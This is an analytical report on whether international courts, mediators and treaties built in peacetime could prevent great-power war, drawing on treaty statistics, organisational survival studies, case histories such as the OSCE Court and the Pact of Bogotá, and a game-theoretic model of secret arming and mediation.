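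In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. China had begun to market a portable laser weapon and the United States was developing others, but no army depended on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years collecting medical evidence and persuading governments that deliberate blinding was abhorrent. The ban, which has no inspectors, was also narrow, since armies could keep lasers that find ranges, dazzle soldiers briefly or damage equipment.

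These agreements show that states can make rules without a catastrophe. Chesterman could reply that none of them was a major change in world order, and that governments negotiated three of the four through the UN, itself a product of war. The three that restrict weapons also cover things governments could do without, and none requires a state to go before a judge. States would find it very hard to give up a weapon that seemed to make a first strike safe, so these cases offer most hope for the period before anyone knows such a weapon would work.

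*(Re)discovering the continent*, by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, gives a better idea of what states normally do because it describes a random sample of 234 treaties registered with the UN. About half have a provision for settling disputes, ranging from friendly talks to mandatory adjudication. Fewer than a third of the environmental treaties have one, compared with roughly twice that share of the human rights treaties. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that such provisions are more common where states are uncertain, are tempted to cheat or may find it hard to keep a promise later. She concluded that states tend to leave out these provisions when they are unlikely to need them.

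States agree to many dispute clauses in peacetime, but few security treaties include penalties for violations. In the same sample, Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found provisions for punishing violations in 46 per cent of economic treaties and 44 per cent of human rights treaties, but in only 17 per cent of security treaties (8 of 47). Some of those eight only let a state complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any penalty.

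The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has no punishment clause, although states have strong reasons to cheat on it. Koremenos argues that its drafters left punishment out on purpose and that everyone understood violators would suffer anyway. This may be right, but the treaty would also lack such a clause if the drafters had been unable to agree on penalties. Her sample also cannot include treaties that states failed to conclude, and those probably concerned some of the most dangerous disputes.

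### Can a narrow escape replace a war?

A near miss could give governments some of the urgency of a war without the deaths. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no quick way to reach each other. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, proposing a way to end the crisis, took about half a day to reach Kennedy in full. By the time Kennedy could answer it, Khrushchev had made a second, tougher demand. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because a broadcast would reach Washington faster than a diplomatic message.

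The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The line, which carried typed messages, opened that August, and leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, after five years of intermittent talks.

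Near misses can therefore speed up agreement, but the hotline was a minimal step. It did not oblige either government to answer, and it provided no neutral investigator or procedure for settling disputes. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, had been a useful mediator during the crisis. He proposed a pause of two or three weeks, and Kennedy asked Khrushchev through him to keep Soviet ships away from the blockade. Yet the superpowers did not strengthen the secretary-general's powers afterwards, and neither accepted wider jurisdiction for the ICJ. The test ban went further than the hotline but had no dispute clause.

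The Cuban missile crisis also made the arms race worse in some ways. Soviet leaders had backed down from a position of nuclear weakness and were determined not to do so again. Their stockpile of warheads more than tripled between 1962 and 1970. The world wars removed some governments and discredited their policies, but a near miss leaves both governments in office and free to decide that they should have been better armed. If governments keep a near miss secret, they face no public pressure over it. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but the public did not learn of it until the 1990s.

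The Dogger Bank incident is a better precedent for dispute settlement. The inquiry into it worked well enough that in 1907 governments expanded the rules for commissions of inquiry from six articles to 28, though they kept the commissions voluntary. Near misses seem to help states improve procedures they have already tried, but seem much less likely to persuade powerful states to accept compulsory ones.

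If a new weapon made it safe to strike first, governments might not get a near miss to learn from. If one serious crisis in three ends in war, the first has a two-thirds chance of being a near miss. If the weapon made attacking so attractive that 70 per cent of crises ended in war, that chance would fall to 30 per cent. A frightening demonstration could come before such a crisis. Chesterman notes that worries about cybersecurity after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, appeared to be changing the calculation over AI controls in mid-2026.

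Preparation in calm times can still help governments act after a near miss. American negotiators had proposed better emergency communications with Moscow in April 1962, six months before the Cuban Missile Crisis, so in December they could return to an idea that both sides already knew. Governments could likewise draft a stronger dispute-settlement treaty, even if few would sign it yet, and propose it again in the months after a scare.

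## Do mechanisms built in calm times hold up when relations worsen?

Treaties made in calm times may end when relations worsen. The commissions for nuclear complaints, for example, ended with their treaties. The illustration in Section 1 allowed for this by assuming that 40 per cent of mechanisms built early would decay before states needed them. That figure was a guess, but judging by researchers' counts of how often international organizations die or fall idle, it may not be far off.

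### How often organizations die or fall idle

*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020) covers 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2006, each with a written charter, at least three member states and its own administration. By 2016, 216 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist.

The breakdown by period and type counts against Bostrom's advice more than the total does. Organizations ended at the highest rates in the 1930s and 1940s, followed by the 1910s and 1990s, so they tended to disappear during wars, depressions and sudden shifts in power. Security and judicial bodies ended most often. A security organization was more than twice as likely to end as a technical one, such as a body that sets standards. New organizations, small ones and those without a central structure were also at greater risk.

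An organization's chances of survival fell fastest in its first three decades and levelled off at around 50 years. This could be another reason to start early, because a court founded now might be past its most fragile years by the time a crisis comes. But the pattern may only mean that weak organizations fail first.

The 39 per cent figure overstates the losses because nearly half of the organizations that died had merged with another or had a successor, as the League of Nations had in the United Nations. Large organizations also last longer. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found only 21 cases of a major organization dying since 1815.

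It also understates the losses, since an organization can exist without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray examined economic organizations from 1950 onwards. She counted one as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52 per cent qualified. Another 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept their offices open but achieved little, and 10 per cent were effectively dead. Organizations did better if they could attract talented staff and let them make decisions.

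If security mechanisms decayed as often as the economic ones Gray studied, 48 per cent would be dead or idle when the warning came. In Section 1's illustration, states that built early would then be ready in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for states that waited. Building early would lose its advantage only if at least 70 per cent of mechanisms were dead or idle by then. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results suggest that security bodies do worse than economic ones, though probably not that much worse.

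An idle organization may also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and held its next full meeting in 2012. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Julia Gray (2026) argues that dormancy can be politically useful because an organization with minimal operations keeps its legal authority and its records at low cost. When the Marshall Plan ended, for example, the European body that had distributed American aid had little left to do, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which now compares and coordinates economic policy.

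### A court without a case

The Court of Conciliation and Arbitration of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include the United States and Russia, is one of the mechanisms that best fit Bostrom's advice. Governments adopted the court's convention in Stockholm in December 1992. Yugoslavia was already at war, but the Cold War was over and relations between the great powers were unusually good. According to the OSCE's *History and mandate*, the convention raised "great expectations".

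Each of the court's member states names two conciliators, an arbitrator and an alternate, and the parties to a dispute choose from this list rather than appear before a permanent bench. According to the OSCE's *The Court's work*, one member can start conciliation against another without its agreement at the time, but arbitration requires both sides to agree.

The OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration has never heard a case. Its leaders told OSCE parliamentarians so in 2023, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Leaders of the OSCE Court brief PA President, Secretary General and Vice-Chair*, and the court's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists dealing with "a first case" as the ultimate goal. The court spent about 110,600 Swiss francs in 2025, and its only employee works part-time. In a simulation in Ljubljana in November 2025, students argued an imaginary dispute in which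 one state had found traces of a chemical linked to mustard gas in a shared river, and the other suspected its neighbour of enriching uranium for weapons.

Limited membership explains much of this. The convention has 34 parties, but Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Turkey are not among them. Ukraine could not use the court against Russia, and Armenia could not use it against Azerbaijan, which had also stayed out. States that did join could still settle disputes elsewhere. Slovenia and Croatia, both parties, took their border dispute to a tribunal they had set up for the purpose.

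The outgoing president, Emmanuel Decaux, still hopes that governments will "finally allow it to prove itself". He points to the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, a little-used procedure from 1991 for sending experts to investigate human rights abuses. States revived it in 2022 to examine abuses in the war in Ukraine, and Russia could not block it because the procedure does not require the accused state's consent. This is a good precedent for fact-finding but less encouraging for conciliation, which needs two governments that want a settlement.

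### Four decades of disuse, then a run of lawsuits

The Pact of Bogotá, the 1948 treaty among American states, long looked just as useless. Its Article XXXI makes the ICJ's jurisdiction compulsory for legal disputes among the members. Infante Caffi (2017) recalls in *The Pact of Bogota* that for decades writers considered the treaty outdated and impractical, partly because several governments had attached broad reservations to it.

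The pact was first seriously tested in 1986, when Nicaragua sued Honduras for letting the Contras, rebels backed by the United States, attack from Honduran territory. Honduras had narrowed its separate declaration under the ICJ's optional clause and argued that this also narrowed its obligations under the pact. The judges rejected this argument and, as Figueredo explains in *The American Treaty on Pacific Settlement (Pact of Bogotá)*, treated Article XXXI as an independent commitment that a state could limit only by a reservation to the pact itself. Since then, states have relied on the article in at least a dozen cases.

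Some of these cases involved soldiers. In October 2010 Nicaragua sent troops into a patch of wetland that Costa Rica, which has no army, also claimed. Costa Rica sued within weeks. In March 2011 the court ordered both governments to keep their personnel out of the area, and in 2015 it ruled that the wetland belonged to Costa Rica. Nicaragua later paid about $379,000 for environmental damage. In 2014 the court gave Peru a large area of sea that Chile had controlled, and Chile accepted the ruling although it had the stronger navy.

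Governments also began to withdraw their reservations when they saw a use for the pact. Peru withdrew several in 2006, two years before it sued Chile. Bolivia withdrew one in 2013, shortly before filing its own lawsuit against Chile, which it lost. Reviving the treaty was therefore easier than negotiating a new one would have been, because a government that wanted to go to court only had to withdraw its own reservations.

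The pact still works in a sudden crisis. On 5 April 2024 Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, Jorge Glas. Mexico sued six days later, relying on Article XXXI of the pact (International Court of Justice, 2024). According to AméricaEconomía, the judges did not think emergency measures were necessary because Ecuador had given assurances three times that it would respect international law. Ecuador filed its own case against Mexico over Glas that same month. Neither government was likely to start a war, but each could take its complaint to the court even though diplomatic relations had broken down.

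Losing a case can still drive a member away. In November 2012 the ICJ confirmed that Colombia owned a group of Caribbean islands but gave Nicaragua much of the surrounding sea. Within days, Colombia announced that it was leaving the pact. Members must give a year's notice, and Nicaragua sued again just before the year was up. In 2016 the judges held that the pact still bound Colombia when that case began, according to the American Society of International Law. Peter Tomka, the court's president at the time of the withdrawal, hoped Colombia would return, but it has not. In remarks published by Colombia Reports, he said he had seen states denounce the court's jurisdiction and then want to use it the next day.

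### What happens when a great power objects

The United States signed the Pact of Bogotá but never ratified it, so the pact is easier to uphold than the mechanism Bostrom has in mind. Three other cases show what powerful states do when a ruling goes against them.

Nicaragua also sued the United States, in April 1984, for arming the Contras and helping to mine its harbours. When it accepted the ICJ's optional clause, the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua filed, Washington announced that it was excluding disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. The judges held it to the six months and accepted the case. The United States then stopped taking part. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was leaving the optional clause altogether, and it has never returned.

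The notice period kept the case going long enough for a ruling, but it did not ensure that the United States would comply. In June 1986 the judges ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government, which had better relations with Washington, dropped the claim in 1991.

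The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a stronger system for settling disputes. Its compulsory rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted against them. The losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms. But the WTO appoints them by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The Obama administration opposed the reappointment of one member in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked all new appointments. Both complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear an appeal.

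Since then, a government that loses a trade case has been able to appeal to a body with no members, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. In 2020 the European Union, China and others agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves instead. More than 50 WTO members now belong to this arrangement. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover appeals in cases against the United States.

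China could not stop the case that the Philippines brought in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It refused to take part or to appoint an arbitrator, but the convention lets the president of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg fill the empty seats. China also argued that in 2006 it had excluded disputes over sea boundaries from arbitration. The arbitrators answered that they could decide what rights the convention gives without drawing a boundary or ruling on who owned any island. In July 2016 they held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea.

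China called the award null and void. It kept the artificial islands it had built, and its coastguard has since used water cannon against Philippine ships. In August 2025 two Chinese vessels collided while chasing a Philippine ship near Scarborough Shoal. The award has had some effect on other governments, including Indonesia, which cited it in 2020 when rejecting Chinese claims near its own waters. But the Philippines has gained little at sea from winning.

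### Features that help a mechanism last

| Mechanism | Can one side start a case? | How a state can escape | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE Court | Conciliation only | Stay out, or reject the proposals | No cases |
| Pact of Bogotá | Yes | Leave with a year's notice | No ICJ cases before 1986, at least a dozen since |
| ICJ optional clause | Yes | Depends on each state's declaration | The United States left after Nicaragua sued |
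| WTO appeals | Yes | Block appointments | No new appeals heard since December 2019 |
| Law of the sea arbitration | Yes, with exceptions | Ignore the award | China rejected the 2016 award |

How a state consents to a court's jurisdiction seems to matter a good deal. Honduras and Colombia were bound by a treaty, so neither could escape a case by changing its own declaration. Under the optional clause, many states can narrow their consent as soon as they foresee a lawsuit. Requiring a year's notice to leave a treaty is useful in a border quarrel. It would also give some warning of more serious trouble, because other governments would want to know why a neighbour was suddenly leaving.

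Appointments are another weak point. A single WTO member can empty the Appellate Body by blocking appointments, whereas China's refusal to appoint an arbitrator did not stop the Philippines' case against it. The ICJ is better protected still, because the General Assembly and the Security Council elect its judges by majority vote, with no veto for permanent members. Copying this voting rule alone would remove one of the simplest ways to disable a court.

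A mechanism also needs routine cases to keep its staff experienced. The Permanent Court of Arbitration was almost idle for much of the twentieth century, but it administered 251 cases in 2025, 53 of them new. Most of its cases now involve companies or investors, not two states. They keep experienced staff in The Hague, but they are only indirect evidence that states would bring the court a dangerous dispute. The OSCE Court has survived because it costs little to run, but it has never handled a case.

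*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that an organization's risk of dying rises with the share of members that leave, but that organizations tend to survive the departure of a region's dominant power. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. The ICJ and the WTO fit this finding so far. But this kind of survival is of limited use against a safe first strike, because a court can do little about a war between two great powers if neither accepts its jurisdiction.

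These features affect whether a case can begin and whether judges are there to hear it. That was enough for Costa Rica, but none of them would have made China or the United States obey. For the strongest states, the evidence from the calm years after 1990 is discouraging. Russia and the United States stayed out of the OSCE Court, and the United States disabled the WTO's appeals process when it no longer liked the results.

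### Is the world still at relative peace?

Bostrom's 2019 advice depends on there still being a calm period to use, and by most counts the world has become more violent since. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its records begin in 1946. It includes only conflicts that kill at least 25 people in battle in a year. The 61 conflicts together caused about 129,000 battle deaths. Most of the conflicts were fought within a country rather than between countries.

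War between states has also become more common. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other for four days in May 2025. Israel and Iran exchanged missiles that June, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A year later, the *Report of OSCE PA President Pere Joan Pons Sampietro* (2026) told parliamentarians that Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine was in its fifth year and that major military operations against Iran had taken place without a UN mandate.

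The great powers are still not fighting each other directly. The last long war between two of them ended in 1953, when American and Chinese troops stopped fighting in Korea. Peace between great powers matters most for Bostrom's advice. But their relations are tense, and Russia is fighting a neighbour that the United States and European governments have armed.

American officials are also openly hostile to some international courts. In November 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, attacked the "weaponization of international law" and warned the International Criminal Court against "quoting laws to men with swords" (AFP, *Rubio takes swipe at international law, attacks ICC*, 2026). That court tries individuals, not states, but a government that talks this way is unlikely to accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction soon. Late 2026 is therefore a poor time to persuade great powers to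 join a new mechanism, and it is a time of relative peace only in the narrow sense that one could still be built before a great-power war.

### A trend or a lucky run?

How urgently governments need to build ways to settle disputes depends partly on why the great powers have avoided war for so long. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the long peace since 1945 is part of a real decline in violence, which he credited to trade, democracy and international organizations, among other causes. If he is right, governments may have more time to build them.

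Statisticians have challenged the claim that the long peace since 1945 shows a lower risk of war, because the largest wars are rare and come at irregular intervals. In a 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, Aaron Clauset found that the record since 1945 was consistent with no change in the underlying risk. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be convincing evidence of a trend. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb had reached a similar conclusion from a much longer list of conflicts.

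Section 3's illustrative figures imply about a 2 per cent chance of a great-power war in any year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is 19 per cent, so a peace this long would not be very surprising. This calculation does not count the Korean War as a great-power war. The peace would have to last until about 2094 for the chance to fall below 5 per cent.

The same calculation also counts against the sceptics, because a real improvement would be just as hard to detect. If the risk had halved to 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 peaceful years would be 44 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 69 per cent. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård analysed wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and concluded that wars between states had probably become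 less deadly since the middle of the twentieth century.

The evidence slightly favours the view that the risk of war has fallen since 1945, but it does not show why. If the main reason is nuclear deterrence, a weapon that made it safe to strike first would remove it, and the decades since 1945 would be a poor guide to the future. If trade or habit matters more, some restraint might survive such a weapon. States have reason to build dispute-settlement mechanisms now in either case, but the need is more urgent if deterrence is the main reason.

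### What governments are building now

China has sponsored the most conventional new body, the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), which opened its headquarters in Hong Kong in October 2025. By August 2026, 46 states had signed its convention and 16 had ratified it, double the number at the opening, according to The Standard (2026). It can mediate between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies. IOMed suits a government that dislikes compulsory rulings, as China does in the South China Sea.

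The first dispute IOMed settled was between a Chinese company and a Singaporean company over contracts for hiring a ship. IOMed's *Global Mediation Summit Held in Hong Kong* (2026) announced the settlement in May. The headline of Shao (2026), *IOMed settles maritime dispute between China, Singapore*, makes it sound like a dispute between the two governments, but Singapore is not a member of IOMed. The case does show that the staff can complete a mediation. IOMed held its first online training session on disputes between states in June 2026, but has not announced that it has settled one.

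The Board of Peace began as part of President Trump's plan for Gaza. In November 2025 the Security Council, with Russia and China abstaining, welcomed it as a transitional authority there until the end of 2027 and authorized an international force to work with it. The charter that Trump and other leaders signed at Davos in January 2026 does not mention Gaza and covers any area where conflict has broken out or threatens to. It names Trump as chairman, requires his approval for decisions and gives him the final say on what the charter means. Members serve three-year terms unless they pay more than $1 billion in the first year.

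A mediator backed by money and troops may well persuade governments that would ignore a judge. But the Board depends heavily on one man, and a state he disliked would have little reason to trust it with a dispute. The Board would be very unlikely to seem neutral after a change of mood in Washington.

The Security Council still has the widest powers on paper, but its permanent members often use the veto to protect themselves or their friends. Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States blocked six on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, which may embarrass the government that cast it but does not overturn it. The Council can still act when no permanent member objects strongly enough to veto, as it did over the Board of Peace.

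| | Access without fresh consent | Binding outcome | Fact-finding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOMed | No | Only terms that the parties accept | Depends on the parties | None of its own |
| Board of Peace | No procedure for suing or summoning a state | Depends on the chairman and the states involved | No independent investigators | A force in Gaza only |
| Security Council | Any UN member can raise a dispute | Not for settlement terms | Can investigate | Sanctions or force, subject to veto |
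| A revised UN Charter | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last row depends on governments agreeing to revise the Charter. Campaigners, including the Article 109 Coalition, want governments to hold the review conference that Article 109 provides for. Calling one requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council, and no permanent member can veto the call. The Assembly agreed in principle to hold such a conference in 1955 but never set a date.

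Changing the text is much harder than calling the conference. An amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of UN members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States, Russia or China could therefore block compulsory jurisdiction by not ratifying it. One modestly hopeful precedent is the enlargement of the Security Council from 11 members to 15. When the Assembly voted for it in 1963, France and the Soviet Union were against and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change within two years. It did, however, leave their vetoes intact.

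## Could stronger dispute settlement make the world more dangerous?

The permanent members of the Security Council can block any reform that would let a court overrule them, and they do so to protect their freedom of action. But a body able to compel great powers could also be dangerous for everyone else. Mechanisms that compel nobody carry a different risk, because governments that expect help getting out of a crisis may arm more heavily or pick more quarrels.

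People take more risks when someone else limits the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2008 that this happened in the Balkans, where hope of foreign military help encouraged weaker groups to provoke stronger ones. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, cite his evidence and ask whether peace talks could have a similar effect. They find that direct talks between rivals can raise the total risk of war, while a mediator who handles information carefully can lower it.

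### A model of secret arming

Two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each first decides in secret whether to arm, which costs *k* and makes it strong. War shrinks the prize to *v*. States of equal strength are equally likely to win, so each expects *v*/2 from a war. A strong state beats a weak one with probability *p*, so it expects *pv*.

To bargain, each of the two states names the share it wants. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each state gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more than 1, the states fight.

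Compare fighting with an equal split, from a strong state's point of view. It gains *pv* − 1/2 by fighting a weak opponent and loses 1/2 − *v*/2 by fighting another strong one. The ratio of the gain to the loss is

γ = (*pv* − 1/2) / (1/2 − *v*/2)

With *p* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8, the gain is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22 and the loss is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, so γ is 2.2. A strong state will then accept half the prize only if it puts the chance that its opponent is also strong at 2.2/3.2 (about 69 per cent) or higher.

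Suppose that arming costs 0.16. In the outcome that is best for the two states together, a strong state demands 0.72 and a weak one demands 0.28. Two weak states end up with half each. The demands of a strong state and a weak state add up to exactly 1. Two strong states demand a total of 1.44 and go to war.

Against a weak opponent, arming raises a state's payoff from 0.50 to 0.72. Against a strong one, it raises the payoff from 0.28 to the 0.40 that the state can expect from war. If *q* is the chance that the opponent has armed, arming is therefore worth

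0.22(1 − *q*) + 0.12*q* = 0.22 − 0.10*q*

This equals the cost of 0.16 when *q* is 0.6, so each state arms with a probability of 60 per cent. The general formula is *q* = γ − 2*k*/(1 − *v*). War breaks out when both arm, which happens 36 per cent of the time.

### How talks can backfire

If the two governments can meet before they bargain and tell each other how strong they are, two strong states have a chance to agree on equal shares instead of fighting. Talks can't always succeed, because if they did, weak states would claim to be strong too. When 60 per cent of states are armed, talks can settle at most about 13 per cent of the disputes between strong states.

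Suppose two armed states settle 10 per cent of their disputes. If states armed as often as before, the risk of war would fall from 36 to 32.4 per cent. But an armed state that meets another now has an expected payoff of 0.41 instead of 0.40, while an unarmed state gets no more than before. The benefit of arming is now 0.22 − 0.09*q*, where *q* is the probability that each state arms, and it stays above the cost of 0.16 until *q* reaches two-thirds. Both states are then armed 44.4 per cent of the time and fight in nine-tenths of those cases, so the risk of war rises to 40 per cent.

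In this model, the total risk of war rises as talks between strong states become more successful. If pairs of strong states settle a share *s* of their disputes, the total risk becomes 0.36/(1 − *s*). The prospect of fighting another strong state discourages states from arming, and successful talks weaken that deterrent by making such a fight less likely.

Meirowitz and colleagues prove this only when the cost of arming is moderate, which in the example is a narrow range from 0.151 to 0.168. Above 0.22, nobody would arm at all. They get similar results when strength varies by degrees and under several other rules for bargaining. The model shows that peace talks can backfire, but not that they usually do.

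### What a discreet mediator changes

The mediator in this model has no money, no forces and no information of its own. As in the related model in Section 2, it hears from each side privately and keeps what it learns to itself.

In the example, when one state is strong and the other weak, the best mediator proposes 0.72 for the strong one and 0.28 for the weak one about 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise proposes an equal split. If both states report that they are strong, it proposes an equal split one time in twelve and otherwise walks out, and they fight. A strong state that is offered an equal split can therefore infer a 69 per cent chance that its opponent is also strong. At that probability, accepting is just as good as fighting.

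Strong states therefore get no more from this mediator than they would from war, while weak states do slightly better than they would without it. Both effects make arming less attractive.

| | War if 60% still arm | Share that arm once states adjust | War once states adjust | What each state can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 36% | 60% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Direct talks | 32% | 67% | 40% | 0.35 |
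| Best mediator | 25% | 55% | 27% | 0.39 |

With the mediator, the risk of war rises from 25 to 27 per cent as states adjust. When fewer states arm, a strong state is more confident that its opponent is weak, so it is less willing to settle for half.

The mediator tries only to settle the dispute in front of it, and the drop in arming is a side effect. Yet Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no institution without inside information or money to reward and punish the parties could do better, even one designed to discourage arming.

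### Lessons for a standing mechanism

Enforcement may add less than it seems to. In Hörner and colleagues' model (Section 2), a mediator did as well as an arbitrator with enforcement power. Meirowitz and colleagues find that this still holds when states choose how much to arm. But their arbitrator acts only after both sides have agreed to arbitrate, and it cannot punish a state for arming or attacking. The result is therefore not evidence against the penalties for a first strike discussed in Section 2.

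Walking out is much harder for a real mediator. In the example, when both states are strong, the mediator has to leave them to fight eleven times out of twelve. The best result is impossible if the combined chance that the mediator fails to leave, or that the two sides make peace after it has left, is more than about 8 per cent. An experienced mediator from the Council of Europe told Meirowitz and colleagues in an interview that mediators understand the value of a credible threat to quit. A standing body could set a deadline for talks in its rules, but governments would press it to continue if a war were about to start.

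People may not behave as the model predicts either. When economists tested the version of the model with fixed arms in a laboratory, players were more honest with a mediator than with each other, but they did not make peace more often, even when a computer followed the best strategy exactly.

The results also depend on secrecy. If arms are hidden, a state sure of peace would save the cost of arming, and a state sure its rival was unarmed would arm. The model therefore always produces some arms and some wars, unless arming costs too much to be worthwhile. Arms can stay partly hidden even when budgets are public, because each state may know what the other spends on a weapon without knowing whether it works.

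Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would lead to more arming or less. The example suggests inspections could do both good and harm. Suppose inspectors revealed each side's strength and the two sides always struck a deal, in which a strong state got 0.72 against a weak one and the shares were otherwise equal. Arming would then raise a state's share by 0.22 whatever its opponent did. Every state would arm and none would fight, but each would be left with only 0.34, less than in any row of the table. To avoid this, the inspections would have to come with an agreement to limit arms.

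A standing mechanism should therefore do more than let rivals talk to each other. The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission had no neutral member, which is the riskier arrangement in the model. But it dealt mostly with weapons that both sides could watch by satellite, so the model's assumption that states arm in secret fits it poorly. Where arms are easier to hide, a private mediator looks safer. The mediator should probably be separate from any inspectors, because a mediator that has to publish what it knows can't keep a state's weakness from its rival.

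*Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2022) finds that when outsiders make war less destructive for everyone, they also make it more likely. Making it more expensive to arm also makes destructive wars more likely. Some other kinds of intervention make war less likely.

The model doesn't describe Bostrom's safe first strike, because in the model it makes no difference who attacks first, and war damages the prize whoever wins. If war destroyed more than half the prize, even a state certain to win would do better by sharing it equally. The model applies better to the years before such a strike is possible, when rivals are deciding whether to develop the weapon in secret.

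### A body that nobody can refuse

Bostrom wants a global institution that could go beyond mediation and impose its will on any state, but he accepts that it might do harm. He writes that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. It would also be further from its citizens than a national government is, so people might see it as less legitimate, and it could become sluggish or drift from the public interest. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

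Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, one dominant superpower would be enough, so the institution would not have to be legitimate (Section 1). That would stop a war between rivals by leaving only one of them with any power. Other countries would have to trust a government they had not elected and could not remove.

A dominant power could arise through technology. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, could grow into a world government. It argues that a state-led project would be better than a company-led one, because companies have no experience of handling political power and one person might end up in control of a company's project.

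Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of governance but not for new harms. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson has since suggested one himself, that a world government could decay with no competitor to replace it. He observes that software and legal codes tend to grow more tangled with age until they are very hard to change, that firms grow more slowly as they get older, and that empires fall. Industries with many competing firms keep improving because better firms can replace those that decay. Hanson asks whether very simple, modular institutions might avoid the problem.

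The evidence in Section 7 gives this idea only mixed support. International organizations are most likely to end when they are young, the opposite of what we would expect if they rotted with age. But many of those that survive achieve little, and a body with a monopoly on force could be much harder to close than an idle trade organization. Hanson's *Beware Competent World Govt* raises the reverse problem, describing the most worrying case as a world government that is good at its job but has the wrong values.

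People can often escape a bad national government by leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that a global tyranny might leave them nowhere to go. The institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues that a world government probably isn't needed to solve the world's major problems.

Jebari and Adler are more hopeful in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025). They argue that global institutions with accepted authority to resolve conflicts would make human extinction less likely, partly by ending arms races in which governments neglect safety. For example, the Soviet biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Jebari and Adler think that a voluntary union of sovereign states and a centralized world state would reduce the danger in fairly similar ways. If so, the union is the better choice because it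 concentrates much less power.

### Dividing the power

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney treats anarchy between states and domination by a single ruler as threats to security, and looks for a government that avoids both. He proposes institutions through which states restrain one another. One of his ideas is to give a global agency part of the nuclear launch codes, so that no government could fire its own weapons alone.

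In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) explains why he doesn't expect a conventional world state. States used to form when one group defeated its neighbours and ruled them. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a country but very hard to conquer one, so a world state can't form that way. A weapon that made a first strike safe might change this, because a state that could disarm all its rivals in a day could then dictate terms to them. This is another reason to build shared restraints before such a weapon exists.

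To see what dividing control can do, suppose that five independent authorities hold keys to a dangerous power. Over some period, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming under the control of people who would misuse the power, and in an emergency each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to act.

| Keys needed to act | Chance that bad hands hold enough keys | Chance that refusals block a justified action |
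|---|---|---|
| One holder, one key | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

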